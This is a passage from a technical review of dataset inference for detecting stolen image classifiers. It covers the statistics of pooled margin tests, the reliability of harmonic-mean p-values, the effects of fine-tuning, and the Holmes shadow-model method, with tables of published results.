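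In the example, the correction raises the standard deviation for a stolen model from 42 to 52. The halfway threshold is then 8.7 standard deviations below the expected gap instead of 10.6, and the probability of missing the stolen model rises from about 10⁻²⁶ to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸. Both probabilities rely on the bell curve so far from its centre that their exact values are unreliable, but an owner who tests with the whole dataset would still practically never be wrong.

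### Revealing only some of the records

No owner wants to test with the whole dataset, because it would have to send all 50,000 records to the competitor. Szyller and colleagues object that the theorem's success depends on doing so. They repeat the calculation for an owner who reveals *k* private records and uses *k* comparison records. For an independent model, the difference between the means then has variance 2*mD*σ⁴/*k*. With the threshold still at *D*σ²/2, the probability of a false positive is

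1 − Φ(√(*kD*)/(2√(2*m*)))

With *k* = *m*, this reduces to the error in Theorem 3. With *k* = 10 in the example, the false positive rate is 44 per cent. The test also misses about 44 per cent of stolen models, so it is right only 56 per cent of the time. To bring the error down to 1 per cent, the owner must reveal about 2,400 records, or nearly 5 per cent of the dataset. (The shared weights hardly matter here. For a stolen model they change the variance from 2*mD*σ⁴/*k* to (2*m*/*k* + 1)*D*σ⁴, which makes a noticeable difference only when *k* is a large part of *m*.)

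Although the accuracy in Theorem 3 is independent of *m*, the number of records needed to reach a given accuracy grows in proportion to the dataset. For 5 million records and the same *D*, the owner would have to reveal about 240,000. Owners could halve the number of private records needed by using a very large set of comparison records, which they can reveal without losing privacy. This would almost eliminate the noise in the comparison mean, so about 1,200 private records would be enough in the original example.

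The 44 per cent false positive rate comes from setting the threshold at half the gap. With ten records, the standard deviation of the difference is more than three times the gap, so an independent model will often exceed that threshold by chance. But dataset inference, by definition, requires the owner to cap false positives at α, which means setting the threshold according to the noise. In the linear model, a test calibrated to α = 0.01 keeps false positives at 1 per cent however few records the owner reveals, and it detects a stolen model with probability of about Φ(√(*kD*/2*m*) − 2.33). Azize and Basu derive a formula of the same form for a single record.

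The following table compares the two thresholds for *D* = 900 and *m* = 50,000.

| Private records revealed | False positives, halfway threshold | Stolen models detected, halfway threshold | Stolen models detected, false positives held at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44% | 56% | 2% |
| 50 | 37% | 63% | 5% |
| 100 | 32% | 68% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 7% | 93% | 75% |
| 2,400 | 1% | 99% | 99% |

With too few records, a calibrated test gives inconclusive results rather than false accusations. This depends on the private and comparison records coming from the same population, a condition that is built into the linear model but that a real owner has to arrange. Having too few records is still a practical problem, because a test that detects 2 per cent of stolen models is nearly useless.

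### Whether so much noise would ruin the classifier

Theorem 3 needs many noise dimensions. Szyller and colleagues argue that an accurate classifier cannot have them, because noise drowns out the signal. They show that the classifier labels an unseen record correctly with probability

1 − Φ(−*m*‖*u*‖²/(√(*mD*)σ²))

This falls as *D* rises. If the signal is weak, with ‖*u*‖ at most 1/√*m*, and σ² is greater than 1/(10√*m*), the accuracy is at most 1 − Φ(−10/√*D*). This limit is 99.92 per cent for *D* = 10, 63 per cent for the 900 dimensions in the original example, and 62 per cent for *D* = 1,000.

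If *D* has to be small, dataset inference has a high false positive rate even in the linear model. With *D* = 10, *m* = 50,000 and the halfway threshold, Szyller and colleagues find a rate of 0.309 when the owner reveals 10,000 records. By the same formula, the rate would still be 0.13 if the owner revealed all 50,000.

But the limit on *D* follows from the assumption about the signal. In the original model, *u* is a fixed property of the data, like the shape of a truck, and there's no reason for it to weaken as the owner collects more photographs. The accuracy formula has *m*‖*u*‖² in the numerator and only √*m* in the denominator, so for a fixed signal, accuracy improves with more data. With *D* = 900 and *m* = 50,000, the classifier reaches 99 per cent accuracy once ‖*u*‖ is about 0.56σ, which is less than the typical size of a single noise coordinate. The weak-signal assumption allows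 at most 0.21σ at the lowest permitted noise level. The gap of *D*σ² doesn't depend on *u*, so a strong signal makes the classifier accurate without weakening the test.

The assumption is also harsher than the 99.92 per cent suggests, since that figure is an upper bound at the lowest permitted noise. Szyller and colleagues illustrate the lemma with 500 records and σ² = 0.0625, which they chose to be close to CIFAR-10. This noise level is 14 times the permitted minimum. With these numbers and the strongest signal they allow, their formula gives an accuracy of 59 per cent for *D* = 10. Under their assumptions, the classifier would be poor at this noise level even with few noise dimensions. The lemma shows that dataset inference struggles under one set of conditions in the linear model, where the classifier may be too inaccurate to be of much value to a thief.

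### Why ten records were enough for deep networks

In the linear theory, pooling works because training shifts every record's prediction margin slightly in the same direction, while averaging reduces the random noise. The theory doesn't explain how Maini and colleagues got strong results from only ten private records. With *k* = 10, *D* = 900 and *m* = 50,000, it predicts a typical p-value of about 0.38 for a stolen model. In their CIFAR-10 experiments with Blind Walk, the p-value was about 10⁻² or less for all six kinds of copied model, and about 10⁻⁴² for the owner's own model.

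More noise dimensions alone are unlikely to account for this. The linear model would need about 216,000 of them for a test on ten records to detect 99 per cent of stolen models at a 1 per cent false positive rate. That is more than four for every training record and about 70 times the number of pixel values in a CIFAR photograph. Visiting the records more often under the same training rule would not help either, because a hundred passes would multiply every weight by a hundred, and the gap and the noise would grow by the same factor.

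The linear model's one-pass rule adds each record with equal weight, however well the classifier already handles it. A deep network's usual training objective gives the most weight to records with low margins, which can bring all the margins up to a similar level. *Provable Privacy Attacks on Trained Shallow Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Vardi and Safran, 2024) proves an extreme case for two-layer networks. If training has converged to a solution of a maximum-margin problem and the training records are nearly at right angles to one another, then with high probability every training record gets a score of exactly the same size and an unseen record gets a much smaller one, so one record would be enough to tell whether the network was trained on it.

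However, the proof by Smorodinsky and colleagues requires far fewer records than dimensions. For records spread evenly over a sphere, the number of records must be small compared with the square root of the number of dimensions. For CIFAR-10, that means well below 55 records, while the training set has 50,000. Smorodinsky and colleagues also found the pattern in experiments outside these conditions, including with deeper networks and MNIST, so the mechanism may operate where the theorem doesn't apply.

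The relevant number of dimensions may also be the number of adjustable weights rather than pixels. Maini and colleagues argue that dataset inference only gets easier as models gain parameters, which would make the linear model a conservative test case. *Parameters or Privacy* (Tan, Mason and colleagues, 2022) gives this some support. It proves that in linear regression with more parameters than records, vulnerability to membership inference increases with the number of parameters, and it finds the same behaviour in more complex models. However, this result concerns single records, and Szyller and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about dataset inference in a theorem on deep networks.

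Some of the ten-record success may have nothing to do with memorisation. Averaging also preserves any consistent difference between private and comparison records. The linear model excludes such differences by drawing both groups from the same population. A strong result on stolen models cannot rule this explanation out, so the owner also has to run the test on independent models that are new to both the owner and the confidence regressor.

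## From margins to a verdict

For each record, the confidence regressor turns the 30 distances from MinGD or Blind Walk into one score. Maini and colleagues then use a standard statistical test to compare the average scores of private and comparison records.

### The procedure

1. The owner measures the 30 distances for a set of private records and a set of comparison records on its own model.
2. The owner trains the confidence regressor on these measurements to give private records low scores and comparison records high scores.
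3. The owner takes fresh records of both kinds, in equal numbers, and measures their distances on the suspect model in the same way.
4. The regressor turns each fresh record's distances into a score.
5. A one-sided two-sample t-test checks whether the comparison records' mean score exceeds the private records' mean score by more than chance would explain. If the p-value is below α, the verdict is "stolen". Otherwise it is "inconclusive".

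The first two steps use only the owner's model, so they can use thousands of private records without revealing any of them. The competitor sees only the records in step 3. Those records need to be new to the regressor because it may have fitted accidental features of its training records, which would exaggerate the difference between the groups.

### What the regressor does

The regressor is a two-layer network that uses the tanh function, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The training loss is −*g* for a comparison record with score *g* and +*g* for a private record, so training pushes comparison scores up and private scores down. The loss doesn't limit how far the scores can go, so the tanh presumably applies to the final output and keeps every score between −1 and 1. The effect size Δμ, the comparison mean minus the private mean, could then never exceed 2, and the largest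 value in the 2021 paper is 1.967.

A plain average of the distances would not work well because the norms have such different scales. In the invented frog example, the average would depend almost entirely on the Laplace walks. The regressor can learn how much weight to give each distance. It trains on the owner's model because that is the only model whose training records the owner knows.

This assumes that training leaves a similar pattern in other models. A suspect model may have wider margins than the owner's model for all photographs, whether or not it was trained on them. That would lower the scores of both groups, and most of the shift would cancel when the test subtracts one mean from the other. But if nearly all the scores were close to −1, the two means could differ only slightly.

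(In their plain-language account, Maini and colleagues describe the scores the other way round, with higher confidence for training records. The test is the same apart from the sign.)

### A worked test

Suppose the owner tests ten private and ten comparison records. The comparison scores average 0.5, the private scores average −0.5, and the standard deviation within each group is 1.0. The difference between the means is 1.0, and its standard error, the typical size of its chance variation, is

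1.0 × √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 0.447

The *t* statistic is the difference divided by the standard error, or about 2.24. The p-value is the probability of getting a *t* at least this large if the true means were equal. Here it is about 2 per cent, which is above α = 0.01, so the verdict is "inconclusive".

The table shows how the result changes with more records or less variable scores.

| Records of each kind | Difference in means | Standard deviation | *t* | p-value |
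|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.24 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.16 | 0.0015 |
| 40 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.47 | 0.00001 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 4.47 | 0.00015 |

Quadrupling the number of records doubles *t*, and so does halving the standard deviation. The p-values in the last two rows still differ, because ten records give a less reliable estimate of the standard deviation than forty do and the test allows for this. (Scores between −1 and 1 could not vary quite as much as the first three rows assume, so the example is slightly pessimistic.)

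The observed difference also varies with the records drawn. If the true difference is one standard deviation, a test with ten records of each kind gives a p-value below 0.01 only about 40 per cent of the time, while a test with forty of each kind does so about 98 per cent of the time.

### What α guarantees

If the owner sets α at 0.01 and the test's assumptions hold, the test will flag at most 1 per cent of independent models. The share of flagged models that are independent can be much higher. Suppose an owner tests 1,000 models, of which 10 are copies, and detects 8 of the copies. If the test also flags 1 per cent of the 990 independent models, or about 10, more than half of the developers the owner accuses will be innocent.

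The guarantee applies to a single test for which the owner fixed the number of records in advance. An owner who reveals one record at a time and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.01 has many chances to get a false positive, so the false positive rate will be higher than 1 per cent.

The t-test only tests a hypothesis about mean scores. The suspect model is fixed, and the p-value accounts only for chance in which records the owner drew. A small p-value is therefore evidence that this model's mean score differs between the owner's records and the comparison records. To conclude that the model was trained on the owner's data, the owner also needs to know that an independent model would not show such a difference.

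### When the two groups are exchangeable

Private and comparison records are exchangeable if swapping them would not change the distribution of their scores under an independent model. This holds by construction in the linear model, and it is plausible for a benchmark whose creators randomly split one collection into training and test images. A company that has to look elsewhere for comparison photographs can't be sure that they are exchangeable with its private ones.

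The two groups may come from different sources. If the company's photographers shoot trucks against plain backgrounds and the comparison photographs come from the web, any competent model may place the company's trucks farther from its decision boundaries.

A difference in dates can have the same effect. If the company took its photographs ten years ago and the comparison photographs are new, the comparison photographs will show truck designs that are rare in older training collections. An independent model trained on an older collection would classify them with less confidence.

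Even photographs from the same camera can differ in preprocessing. Resizing and compression smooth out fine detail, which may affect how much noise it takes to change a model's answer. If the owner stores its private photographs in one format and downloads the comparison photographs in another, Blind Walk may detect the difference between the formats.

Near-duplicates also make the comparison unfair if an independent developer trained on public near-copies of the private photographs. Near-duplicates within the test sample violate another assumption of the t-test, that each record provides independent evidence. If each group of ten in the worked example consisted of five photographs and a near-copy of each, the owner would effectively have only five records per group, and the p-value would be about 0.08 instead of 0.02.

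The regressor can make an unfair comparison worse. It learns to distinguish private from comparison records on the owner's model, but it cannot separate the effect of training from any other difference between the two groups. If sharpness, for example, distinguishes the groups better than training does, the regressor will mostly measure sharpness and will find the same difference in an independent model.

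Revealing more records does not help, because it makes the t-test more sensitive to any difference between the two groups, including differences not caused by training on the dataset. If an independent model's mean scores for the two groups differ by half a standard deviation, about 45 records from each group are enough to produce a typical p-value of 0.01.

### The 2021 experiments

Maini and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and ImageNet. For the two CIFAR datasets, the owner's model was a Wide ResNet, an image classifier with 28 layers and ten times as many channels per layer as a standard ResNet. They trained it on the full datasets with dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's units (here 30 per cent) during training to reduce overfitting. Earlier studies of membership inference had often trained on small subsets, which makes models overfit and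 training records easier to spot.

They then made six kinds of copied model. For the copy with a different architecture, they trained a version of ResNet-18, a smaller network, on the owner's CIFAR or SVHN data. For ImageNet, they used the three pretrained classifiers described earlier. The comparison records were the benchmarks' test or validation images.

The table gives the Blind Walk results for exact copies and for models trained directly on the owner's data, with ten private records per test. The p-values are rounded to powers of ten.

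| Dataset | Suspect model | Δμ | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Owner's model | 1.823 | 10⁻⁴² |
| CIFAR-10 | Different architecture | 1.400 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| CIFAR-100 | Owner's model | 1.967 | 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| CIFAR-100 | Different architecture | 1.471 | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| SVHN | Owner's model | 0.950 | 10⁻⁸ |
| SVHN | Different architecture | 0.450 | 10⁻² |
| ImageNet | Owner's model | 1.868 | 10⁻³⁴ |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 0.790 | 10⁻³ |
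| ImageNet | Inception V3 | 1.085 | 10⁻⁵ |

The owner's own models are an easy case, because the regressor trained on distances from the same model. Those results show that the regressor works on fresh records. The other rows show that it also works on models with a different structure, although Δμ is smaller every time. The weakest result is for the second SVHN model, whose p-value before rounding could be above or below 0.01.

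The ImageNet results are the best evidence that the pattern carries over between models, since AlexNet and Inception V3 are very different from a Wide ResNet and were trained separately. But the experiment had no independent model as a control. If ImageNet's training images are slightly easier than its validation images, some of the difference would appear even in a model that had never trained on ImageNet.

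The CIFAR experiments included a control, which the test did not flag. Its Δμ was −0.397 on CIFAR-10 (p = 0.675) and −1.793 on CIFAR-100 (p = 1). The CIFAR-100 value is almost as large as a stolen model's, but in the opposite direction, which a one-sided test does not detect. One would expect this result from a model trained on the comparison records, and Szyller and colleagues report that the control was trained on them.

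### A hundred tests in one p-value

A single t-test on ten records of each kind could hardly produce a p-value of 10⁻⁴², because it would need a *t* of about 800. With a Δμ of 1.823, the standard deviation of the scores would have to be about 0.005, on a scale from −1 to 1.

The published figures combine many tests. Maini and colleagues repeated each test 100 times on records sampled at random with replacement, which means that the same record can be drawn more than once. They then took the harmonic mean of the 100 p-values:

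100 / (1/*p₁* + 1/*p₂* + … + 1/*p₁₀₀*)

The smallest p-values dominate this formula. If 99 tests give 0.5 and one gives 0.000001, the ordinary mean is about 0.495 but the harmonic mean is about 0.0001. With 100 tests, the harmonic mean is never more than 100 times the smallest p-value. It is also never less than the smallest p-value, so at least one of the tests behind the figure of 10⁻⁴² must have given 10⁻⁴² or less.

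The tanh function probably explains such extreme values. Suppose that 90 per cent of the private records score almost exactly −1, 90 per cent of the comparison records score almost exactly 1, and the rest score 0. Δμ is then 1.8, close to the published figure. A typical test would draw one record that scores 0 in each group and give a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁰. About 12 of the 100 tests would draw no such records. Because the scores within each group would then hardly vary, the p-values of these tests would be vastly smaller, and they alone would determine the harmonic mean.

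This would make the exponent very unstable, and the published results suggest that it is. When Szyller and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with the original code, the owner's model had a Δμ of 1.59 and a p-value of about 10⁻²¹. Δμ differed modestly from the original result, but the p-value differed by 21 orders of magnitude. In the original results, a fine-tuned copy had a Δμ of 1.839, slightly larger than that of the owner's model, but its p-value was 15 orders of magnitude higher. Δμ is therefore a better guide than the p-value to how strongly a model reacts to the private records.

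P-values this small are also doubtful in principle, because the t-test is only approximate when scores do not follow a bell curve. *Asymptotic Theory for Combining Dependent p-Values for Global Hypothesis Testing* (2026) points out that at very small significance levels, a tiny absolute error can be large relative to the p-value. An error of one in a million hardly matters to a p-value of 0.01, but it would make a p-value of 10⁻⁴² meaningless.

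The harmonic mean is meant for combining tests that may depend on one another. Wilson (2019), in *The harmonic mean p-value for combining dependent tests*, developed it for problems such as searching the genome for variants linked to a disease, where a researcher tests many different hypotheses and perhaps only one is true. Giving the smallest p-values the most weight, as the harmonic mean does, makes sense there. The 100 tests in dataset inference all address the same hypothesis with reshuffled data, so the smallest p-value is mostly a result of chance in the shuffling.

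The harmonic mean is also slightly too small to use directly as a p-value. For 100 tests, Wilson calculates that it should be below 0.0092 to justify a claim at the 1 per cent level, and below 0.036 for the 5 per cent level. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Sub-uniformity of harmonic mean p-values*, prove that for independent tests and several kinds of dependent ones, the unadjusted harmonic mean gives too many false positives at every significance level. No single correction works for every number of tests, and if nothing is known about how the tests depend on each other, the correction has to grow with the logarithm of their number. Chen and colleagues instead recommend combining p-values with the Simes or Cauchy combination methods, which are valid under various forms of dependence.

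Neither correction would change the verdict on a model with a p-value of 10⁻¹⁰. The resampling is a bigger concern, because its effect depends on how many records the owner draws from. If all 100 tests reuse the same ten private and ten comparison records, each test contains on average only about 6.5 distinct records of each kind, but the t-test treats all ten as independent. By a rough calculation, a single such test with a nominal false positive rate of 1 per cent would have a real rate of about 5 per cent, and favouring the smallest p-values would raise it further.

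If the tests instead draw from a large pool, the individual p-values are sound, but the combined result uses far more than ten private records: a hundred tests of ten records each could reveal up to 1,000. In the worked example, where a typical single test gave a p-value of 0.02, the harmonic mean of the p-values from 100 such tests would be around 0.0005. An owner willing to reveal that many records would do better to put them all into one t-test.

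### How many records an owner needs

Maini and colleagues report that an owner needed at most 40 private records, and often only 20, to reach a p-value of 0.01. In their plain-language account, they put the maximum at 60. For the CIFAR models trained directly on the owner's data, ten records were more than enough.

These counts come from the combined p-values, so an owner who runs a single test should plan for more records. If the true difference is one standard deviation, it takes about 28 records of each kind to get a p-value below 0.01 nine times out of ten, and about four times as many if the difference is half that. The owner can estimate the difference in advance by making and testing copies of its own model, which reveals nothing to the competitor.

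### When the competitor used only part of the data

A competitor may mix some of the owner's records into a larger collection of its own. Maini and colleagues simulated this with SVHN, which has a set of "extra" images besides its training and test sets. They treated the training set as the owner's private data and trained the competitor's models on the extra images plus a varying share of the private ones. The results with ten private records were as follows.

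| Share of the owner's data used | Δμ | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.172 | 0.308 |
| 30% | 0.499 | 0.0079 |
| 50% | 0.514 | 0.0058 |
| 70% | 0.576 | 0.0025 |
| 100% | 0.566 | 0.0035 |

The test flagged every model that had used some of the owner's data, and did not flag the one that had used none. With 50 private records, the p-value was about 0.001 for all four shares from 30 per cent upwards. The unflagged model's p-value rose as the owner revealed more records. That model is a fairer control than the one in the CIFAR experiments because it had trained on neither the private nor the comparison records, but it is only one model.

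The paper describes Δμ as increasing with the overlap, but it hardly changes between 30 and 100 per cent. If the owner drew its ten records at random from the whole private set, only about three of them would have been in the 30 per cent that the competitor used, so the average effect should be much smaller than at 100 per cent. A straight line between the results for 0 and 100 per cent would give a Δμ of about 0.05 at 30 per cent, not 0.499. The ten records may have come from the part that the competitor used. Alternatively, training on some of the private images may have also widened the margins of the others, for example because both included digits cut from the same photograph.

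A real owner would not know which of its records the competitor had taken. If the competitor used only a share λ of the dataset, and the unused records behave like comparison records, the expected difference shrinks to λ times its full size. The owner then needs roughly 1/λ² times as many records to get the same *t*. At 30 per cent overlap, that is about 11 times as many, so a test that needed 28 private records at full overlap would need about 300.

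In *How much of my dataset did you use?*, Tong, Ye and colleagues argue that this makes tests fragile if they assume a developer used either all of a dataset or none of it. They propose estimating the proportion used instead.

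## Models that have been fine-tuned

A dispute over photographs can involve fine-tuning in three ways. The competitor may take the company's model and train it further on other images. It may download a general-purpose model and fine-tune it on the company's photographs. Or the company and an honest competitor may both have started from the same public model and each fine-tuned it on their own data. A good test would flag the competitor's model in the first two cases but not in the third.

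### Fine-tuning a copied model

Fine-tuned copies were among the easiest to detect in the 2021 experiments. Using Blind Walk and ten private records, Maini and colleagues found a Δμ of 1.839 on CIFAR-10 (p = 10⁻²⁷), 1.423 on CIFAR-100 (p = 10⁻¹⁰) and 0.581 on SVHN (p = 10⁻⁴). Δμ was no smaller than for the owner's model on CIFAR-10, but it was 28 per cent smaller on CIFAR-100 and 39 per cent smaller on SVHN.

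The fine-tuning was mild, however. The CIFAR copies were fine-tuned for five epochs, or passes through the data, on 500,000 images from TinyImages, a web collection that also supplied CIFAR-10's photographs. This was a substantial amount of training, with half as many examples as the copies with a different architecture were trained on in 100 epochs on the owner's data. But the task stayed the same and the labels came from the owner's model, so fine-tuning mostly reinforced the boundaries the copies already had. For example, if the owner's model classified an image as a frog, the copy was trained to do the same.

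Maini and colleagues concede that detection becomes less likely if a copier extracts a model and later fine-tunes it on a different dataset. They reply that having to fine-tune makes copying more expensive, which is what a defence should do, and that the copier risks losing accuracy through catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data destroys what a network learned earlier. This reply is persuasive if a competitor wants to sell a classifier for the same ten categories, but a competitor who wants the model for another purpose loses little if it forgets them.

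### How fast the trace fades

In the linear model, fine-tuning cannot remove a training record's contribution to the weights. Each step on a new record adds that record's noise, so the margin gap stays at *D*σ² while the noise around it grows. If the competitor fine-tuned on as many new records as the owner had used, the owner would need to reveal about twice as many private records as without fine-tuning.

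Deep networks do forget, and the most detailed measurements come from a language model. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* repeated a 50-billion-token stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, inserting thousands of documents at known points. The developer's own run, which used the same data without these documents, served as the baseline. Every 1,000 updates, the study measured how much more the inserted documents had gained in probability than similar documents it had left out. The effect was largest just after the model saw a document, then faded:

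| Further updates | Share of the peak remaining | Records needed, relative to the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000–2,000 | 68% | 2 times |
| 4,000–6,000 | 39% | 7 times |
| 12,000–16,000 | 19% | 28 times |

The last column is a rough calculation that assumes the spread of the scores stays the same. If a classifier's margin gap faded this way, a test that needed 28 private records at the peak would need nearly 800 at the end. The true losses are somewhat larger, because the first measurement came an average of about 500 updates after the model saw the document.

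The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, affects how strong a document's trace is and how long it lasts. The rate fell to zero over the stage. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 updates had a peak almost four times as high as those inserted after update 20,000, but kept only 21 per cent of it, while the later documents kept 82 per cent of theirs. The two effects nearly cancelled, so early and late documents left similar traces in the finished model. This balance depends on the learning-rate schedule. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) found that texts seen earlier in training were less vulnerable.

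Fine-tuning may erase less than these figures suggest. In the OLMo study, 89 per cent of the average effect survived when both runs went through the developer's full post-training recipe, which turns a raw language model into an assistant. The effect present before post-training had already outlasted an earlier stage, so it may have been the more durable part. The scores also became more variable. By the study's calculation, a test that needed 13 matched pairs of documents before post-training would need about 21 afterwards.

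### When the old labels no longer exist

Dataset inference is harder if the competitor replaces the last layer of the company's classifier with one trained to distinguish breeds of dog. The new model has no label "truck", so every Blind Walk from a photograph of a truck would end before its first step, giving a distance of zero for both private and comparison records. MinGD would also fail, because its target classes would be missing.

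One possible repair is to use the new model's answer to the unaltered photograph as the starting label. *DeepTaster* (Park, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2022), which identifies training datasets from patterns in adversarial images, similarly relabels test images from a different domain with the model's own predictions. Blind Walk could then measure how much noise changes a truck's label from "beagle" to "poodle". But the competitor never trained the boundary between beagles and poodles on the company's trucks, so there is no direct reason for that boundary to lie farther from them. Any trace would have to come through the earlier layers, which still supply the features the new layer uses.

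Early evidence suggested that fine-tuning removes the traces of a model's original training data. In *Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning in the Wild*, Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained a network on Caltech101, a collection of pictures of 101 kinds of object, and fine-tuned all its layers on three other image collections. They measured how often a membership attack scored an original training image above an unseen one. The rate fell from 0.906 before fine-tuning to between 0.495 and 0.528 afterwards, where 0.5 is chance. They concluded that the fine-tuned model would not reveal who or what was in the original training data.

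In *TMI! Finetuned Models Leak Private Information from their Pretraining Data*, Abascal, Wu and colleagues (2023) found traces of the original training data in fine-tuned models by training their attack on the probabilities of all the new labels. In one example, including a photograph of a dugong in the original training data made fine-tuned models more confident in "elephant" and "platypus", but had little effect on their confidence in "scissors". For each photograph, they prepared 128 imitation models, about half of which had trained on the photograph before being fine-tuned for the new task. They then trained a small classifier to distinguish the two groups by their outputs.

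| Original training data | New task | Layers retrained | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Broader CIFAR-100 categories | Last only | 0.78 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | Last only | 0.684 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Caltech101 | Last only | 0.914 |
| CIFAR-100 | 37 breeds of pet | All | 0.55 |

An attack on the original CIFAR-100 model reached 0.83, so moving to broader categories weakened the attack only slightly. Retraining more layers weakened the signal. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the attack identified 41.5 per cent of the Tiny ImageNet training images when only the last layer was new, and 20.6 per cent when fine-tuning had changed 96 per cent of the weights.

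Abascal and colleagues explain the role of the task with a model in which a developer has few records from a new population and wants to estimate its average, so the developer mixes in the average of an older dataset, with weight α. If the old dataset has *n* records with *d* coordinates each, its records score α*d*/*n* higher on average than outside records. The best α is lower when the populations differ more. In an example with 12,000 dimensions, doubling the distance between the populations lowers the best α from 0.77 to 0.51 and the attack's success rate from 0.96 to 0.78.

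These attacks score one record at a time, but an owner could pool the scores. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an owner whose attack has a success rate of 0.684 would need about 60 records of each kind to get a p-value below 0.01 nine times out of ten. At a success rate of 0.55, the owner would need about 800. The owner would also need the model's probabilities and a good guess at how the competitor fine-tuned it. On pet breeds, a simpler attack that used only the probability of the top label did no better than chance. Blind Walk, which doesn't use probabilities, seems poorly suited to such a case.

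### When the owner's data comes last

An owner has a better chance of detecting that their photographs were used if the competitor fine-tuned a general model on them, because these are the last images the model was trained on. In the experiments by Zou and colleagues, the attack's success rate for the fine-tuning data was between 0.954 and 0.998. But the collections were small (one had 8,300 photographs of faces in total) and training ran for 50 epochs, which encourages overfitting. The attack also became much weaker when more of the original layers stayed fixed.

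*A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) reports weaker membership signals for data learned during fine-tuning, in experiments with ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It attributes this to smaller learning rates and gradients, which make the model learn details of individual records more slowly.

The makers of the general model may already have trained it on the photographs, perhaps after collecting them from the web. If so, every model fine-tuned from it could show signs of that training, including models from developers who never handled the company's files. Because the general model is public, the company can check for this by giving it a new last layer, training that layer on other photographs of the same categories, and running the test on the result. If the test flags that model too, a positive result for the competitor's model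 is only weak evidence that the competitor used the company's photographs for fine-tuning.

### Honest models that look like copies

In *Holmes*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested dataset inference on models that shared no fine-tuning data. They randomly split the CIFAR-10 training images into two halves, then fine-tuned a ResNet18 on the first half and a VGG16 on the second, both pretrained on ImageNet. They also fine-tuned a third model, another VGG16, on a noisy version of the second half.

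| Suspect model | Supposed victim | Accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, first half | VGG16, second half | 92.45% | 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| VGG16, second half | ResNet18, first half | 92.94% | 10⁻²⁸ |
| VGG16, noisy second half | ResNet18, first half | 63.53% | 10⁻²¹ |

Dataset inference flagged all three as stolen. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the models probably learned similar "common features" from similar fine-tuning images. The two networks shared pre-training data but no weights, so this did not quite test two models built from the same base. Pre-training also seems unnecessary for the error, since *MOVE* (2022) reports it for models with completely different training samples and structures.

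Common features alone cannot explain such small p-values, because they should widen the margins of both private and comparison records. The two groups must also have differed in some way that the regressor detected. A shared base model could make this worse, because both fine-tuned models may inherit the same response to that difference.

### Comparing the suspect with two shadow models

Zhu and colleagues propose Holmes, a method that tries to remove the common features by comparing the suspect model with two shadow models that the owner makes.

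1. The owner selects the 10 per cent of its training photographs that its model has learned best, judged by their low loss (the error that training tries to reduce).
2. It makes a "poisoned" shadow model by adding a small pattern to these photographs, giving them all the same wrong label, and fine-tuning its own model on them and the rest of the data for five epochs. This should disrupt what the model knew about the selected photographs but preserve its general ability.
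3. It makes a "benign" shadow model by fine-tuning the original public model on the owner's data without the best-learned half. This model should share the common features but lack the details of the selected photographs.
4. For each selected photograph, in its original form, the owner subtracts the poisoned model's output from its own model's output, and then from the benign model's output. It trains a small classifier to tell these two kinds of difference apart.
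5. The owner subtracts the poisoned model's output from the suspect's output for 100 of the selected photographs. A paired t-test then checks whether the classifier finds the differences more like those of the owner's model than those of the benign model.

Holmes compares the same photographs across several models and needs no comparison records. However, it requires the suspect model's full outputs and extra training, which takes about two hours on one A100 processor for each shadow model on CIFAR-10.

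Zhu and colleagues tested both methods on CLIP, a large image model trained on pictures and captions, after fine-tuning it on CIFAR-10 or on 200 ImageNet classes. Each cell below gives Δμ with the p-value in brackets. The two methods define Δμ differently, so its size can be compared only within a column.

| Suspect model | Dataset inference, CIFAR-10 | Holmes, CIFAR-10 | Dataset inference, ImageNet | Holmes, ImageNet |
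|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0.96 (10⁻¹⁵) | 0.18 (10⁻¹⁴) | 0.54 (10⁻⁸) | 0.37 (10⁻³⁶) |
| Fine-tuned copy | 0.96 (10⁻¹⁵) | 0.12 (10⁻⁹) | 0.54 (10⁻⁹) | 0.17 (10⁻¹⁰) |
| Distilled with the owner's data | 0.91 (10⁻¹⁴) | 0.18 (10⁻¹²) | 0.51 (10⁻⁸) | 0.27 (10⁻²⁰) |
| Data-free distillation | 0.10 (10⁻³) | 0.13 (10⁻⁹) | 0.15 (10⁻³) | 0.10 (10⁻⁴) |
| Extracted, labels only | 0.02 (0.28) | 0.05 (10⁻⁴) | 0.51 (10⁻⁸) | 0.37 (10⁻³²) |
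| Extracted, full outputs | 0.03 (0.26) | 0.14 (10⁻⁸) | 0.39 (10⁻⁶) | 0.22 (10⁻¹¹) |
| Independent | 0.72 (10⁻⁹) | −0.03 (0.20) | 0.54 (10⁻⁸) | −0.61 (0.99) |

Dataset inference again flagged the fine-tuned copies, and five epochs of fine-tuning did not reduce Δμ. But it also flagged both independent models. On ImageNet, the independent model had the same Δμ as an exact copy. On CIFAR-10, the independent model's Δμ was far higher than those of three copies, so no threshold would have separated independent models from copies.

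Holmes classified every model correctly. It still detected the copied CIFAR-10 model after longer fine-tuning (20 epochs on TinyImages), when Δμ had fallen from 0.18 to 0.11 and the p-value was 10⁻¹⁰. However, the independent models were easier to tell apart from copies than those in the split-half experiment, because they were trained on TinyImages or on ImageNet classes that the owner had not used.

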